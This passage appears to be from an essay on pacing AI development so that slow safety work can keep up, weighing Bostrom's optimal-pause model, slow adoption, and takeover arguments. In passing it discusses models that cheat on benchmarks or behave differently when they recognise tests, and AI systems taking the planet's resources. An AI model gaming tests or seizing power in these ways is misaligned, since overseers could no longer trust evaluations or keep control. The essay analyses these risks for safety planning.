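Long training runs are one source of delay. Developers can spread a run over more chips, but its steps must happen in order because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. If researchers need eight three-month runs, each designed in light of the last, the runs alone will take two years.

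Gaining experience with deployed systems also takes calendar time. Developers can't learn what a system does in its second week, or how its users change once they depend on it, by running thousands of copies for a day. Weapons scientists could speed up the ageing of plutonium, but nobody has an equivalent way to speed up changes in an office or a government.

Some failures appear only at a new level of ability, so nobody can study them until a model reaches that level. For example, neither testing Claude Fable 5.1 nor delaying Fable 5.2 would have shown how much less Fable 5.2 cheats when told it is in a benchmark.

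People also have to agree on what to do. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several things that AI may not speed up much. Improving hardware, strengthening physical security and changing a company's culture can each take months or years. A safety method that needs a large training run may also have to wait for managers to give it computing power that other teams want.

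### Faster work, longer queues

AI has already sped up some stages of science and software enough to show what happens at the other stages. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These are self-reports, and the scientists came from online panels that may have included too many frequent AI users. Still, we should expect a growing backlog when it gets easier to come up with ideas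 but not to run experiments.

The evidence from software is stronger because it includes records of what people did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more "commits", or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose broadly across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

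Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production function in which code and human effort are poor substitutes. With equal weights, a single stage of such a model looks like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ is the output, all set to 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which means that code and human effort are poor replacements for each other. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release the code.

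The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. New apps may also need longer to find users. The bottleneck may be easing, since the first generation of tools raised releases by only 10%. But the results suggest that output at one stage can rise 17-fold without finished work rising nearly as much.

Even a large increase in finished work may not shorten the wait for a particular result. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and models how AI could speed up discovery. If AI did everything except physical work, according to the figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), output would rise 15 to 16 times in some fields, including computing, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time.

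Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times when the slow share is 40%. The model's figure is probably higher because it holds the budget constant, so money saved on analysis can pay for more laboratory work. A field could then finish more two-year experiments each year, but each would still take two years. Alignment needs little laboratory work, so a model that treated only physical work as slow would rank alignment among the fastest fields and leave out most of the time it spends waiting.

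In a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this figure is a forecast about an imagined discovery ten years away and doesn't measure any speed-up so far.

AI can also shorten the slow part by helping people choose what to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing by plausibility, cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. If better choices halved the number of slow experiments in the 20-year programme, they could save up to three of its six slow years. The agents in Anthropic's August study could try 150 fixes per failure, but a company can afford to test only a few in full-size training runs, so choosing the right fixes to test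 matters more than generating more of them.

### The case for stretching the transition

If slow work takes six years and AI goes from its present level to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in two, developers will finish only a third of that work in time. They would have time to finish it if the same progress took ten years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid change would by default leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

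A slower transition might also make agreement easier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which makes the best case for a strategy it attributes to OpenAI, says that gradual progress gives society time to respond and coordinate once the danger is clearer. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher, makes a similar argument about the United States and China. He says people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but with gradual progress they could eventually look at how existing systems behave. He adds that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind, whereas a sudden acceleration could give the leader an overwhelming advantage.

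This is a good case for gradual progress, but people learn very little from extra time alone. Footbridge designers had 28 years to learn from the swaying German bridge before the Millennium Bridge opened, but most did not. A slower transition helps if people use the extra years to run long trials, investigate failures and publish the results. If they ban the experiments along with the products, they may go without the products for years and still learn little.

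### Safety work now, and a pause later

Another approach is to move quickly for now, use AI to work on safety, and save the delay for when it helps most. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends preparing tests, monitors and research proposals in advance, so that developers can immediately use each new model for safety work, including making the next model safer. Its author doubted at the time that AI could run research by itself, but Anthropic's agents have since done so on well-defined problems, which strengthens the case for this approach.

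A pause would then allow much more research than its length suggests. If AI researchers think 15 times as fast as people, they can do 30 months of thinking in a two-month pause, though everyone still has only two months to watch the system at work.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long such a pause should be if we count only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

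People can also launch later, after more safety work. If we ignore the short period of life before the launch and value all future years equally, waiting is worthwhile while

$$\frac{-dr/dt}{1 - r} > m$$

where $r$ is the risk of killing everyone by launching now, $-dr/dt$ is how fast safety work is lowering it, and $m$ is the share of people who die each year in the meantime. Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years makes $m$ 2.5%. With a starting risk of 20%, the simplified rule gives:

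| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of its current level | Already low enough | None |
| 20% of its current level | 10% | 3.1 years |
| 90% of its current level | 1% | 1.3 years |

In the first row, waiting a year lowers the risk from 20% to 19.6%, while 2.5% of people die. In the second, it lowers the risk from 20% to 16%, which outweighs the deaths during the wait. Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern, and the best wait is short when safety progress is very fast or very slow. Someone who wants a long delay therefore has to show that people will learn something during it.

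The 2.5% annual death rate in this calculation looks too high for short waits. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% lengthens the wait in the middle row from about three years to nearly eight, though the present population's death rate would rise as it aged. Bostrom's other results start from the same 2.5%, so many of his recommended waits would probably lengthen too.

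In his more detailed model, the speed of safety progress also changes over time. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real one, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. Nobody has measured these rates. Such a burst of progress is plausible for failures that researchers can provoke in a laboratory, but not for those that take years to appear.

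Bostrom also considers basing the launch on test results instead of a date. In his model, a system with a risk of $r$ passes each test with probability $1 - r$. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Three tests would therefore catch very dangerous systems but hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They would be even less informative for a system that recognises tests, because it might pass every one while its real risk stayed at 80%.

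The strongest objection to Bostrom's conclusion is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he has not analysed which timing would minimise existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation should include the harm done by delay, but it can't settle how much risk the world should accept if it ignores future people.

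Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push the work into secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, capability could jump suddenly when it ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully and to make sure there is a way to check that rivals comply.

### Will slow adoption supply the time?

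Perhaps nobody needs to arrange a delay. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI's large economic effects will take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it.

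According to the essay, adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Developers could not safely let self-driving cars learn from millions of crashes, so the cars took over two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours.

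This argument is convincing for hospitals and roads, and Demirer's results show similar friction even in software. But it depends on the essay's stated view that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. AISI's hacking exercise reached real organisations during a test, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented that. AI companies can also give new models to their own researchers long before hospitals adopt them. Slow adoption therefore leaves more time to address some risks, but very little extra time to deal with a dangerous system inside the company that built it.

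### The step nobody can test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even a slow transition "would very likely be catastrophic", as they write under the question *What if AI is developed only slowly* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are predicting where AI development ends, not how fast it gets there. They argue that AI will gain power as long as it keeps improving, until some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources for itself. The outcome would then depend on whether those systems care about people.

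The best version of this argument is that all the earlier evidence comes from systems that could not have succeeded in taking over, so twenty years of it would leave the same gap as two. Castle Bravo, a 1954 test of a thermonuclear bomb, shows how a new step can go wrong even after an earlier success. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. They had assumed that lithium-7, part of the bomb's solid fuel, would contribute almost nothing. A successful American test in 1952 could not have exposed the mistake because it used liquid fuel without lithium.

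Gradual progress can still make the final step smaller, or give people time to decide against taking it. Forecasts that held for several generations of models might fail for the next one, as the prediction for Castle Bravo did, and if that model can take over, there may be no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that slowness alone doesn't solve this problem, but they need another argument to show that the extra evidence and time to reach agreement would be worth little.

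### What evidence should change the pace

Developers could start by replacing the invented 70% and 95% with measurements. For each safety problem they solve, they could record how long people and agents spent thinking and coding, and how long they waited for a training run, a deployment or a decision. If nearly all the time went on thinking and coding, AI could speed up most of the programme. If the number of untested fixes grew from month to month, more agents would add to it, and developers should slow down or pay for more testing.

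A run of accurate registered forecasts would be better evidence for going faster, especially if some covered behaviour that takes months to appear. Fixes that survive further training would also be better evidence, as would models that behave the same whether or not they classify the situation as a test. A serious failure that nobody forecast should slow things down, even if a fix follows within days, because it shows that the list of known failures was incomplete.

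Reactor regulators could license plants before the LOFT tests finished because they had wide safety margins. Without comparable margins for AI, missing evidence is a reason to wait if someone is collecting it.

The harm from waiting can also change. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, far fewer people would die during a delay, and longer waits would be optimal in Bostrom's model. If weaker AI systems were already helping people build biological weapons, or a less careful rival were about to catch up, each month of delay would be more harmful. Developers should then be more willing to go ahead, but the rival's progress would not be evidence about whether their own system was safe.
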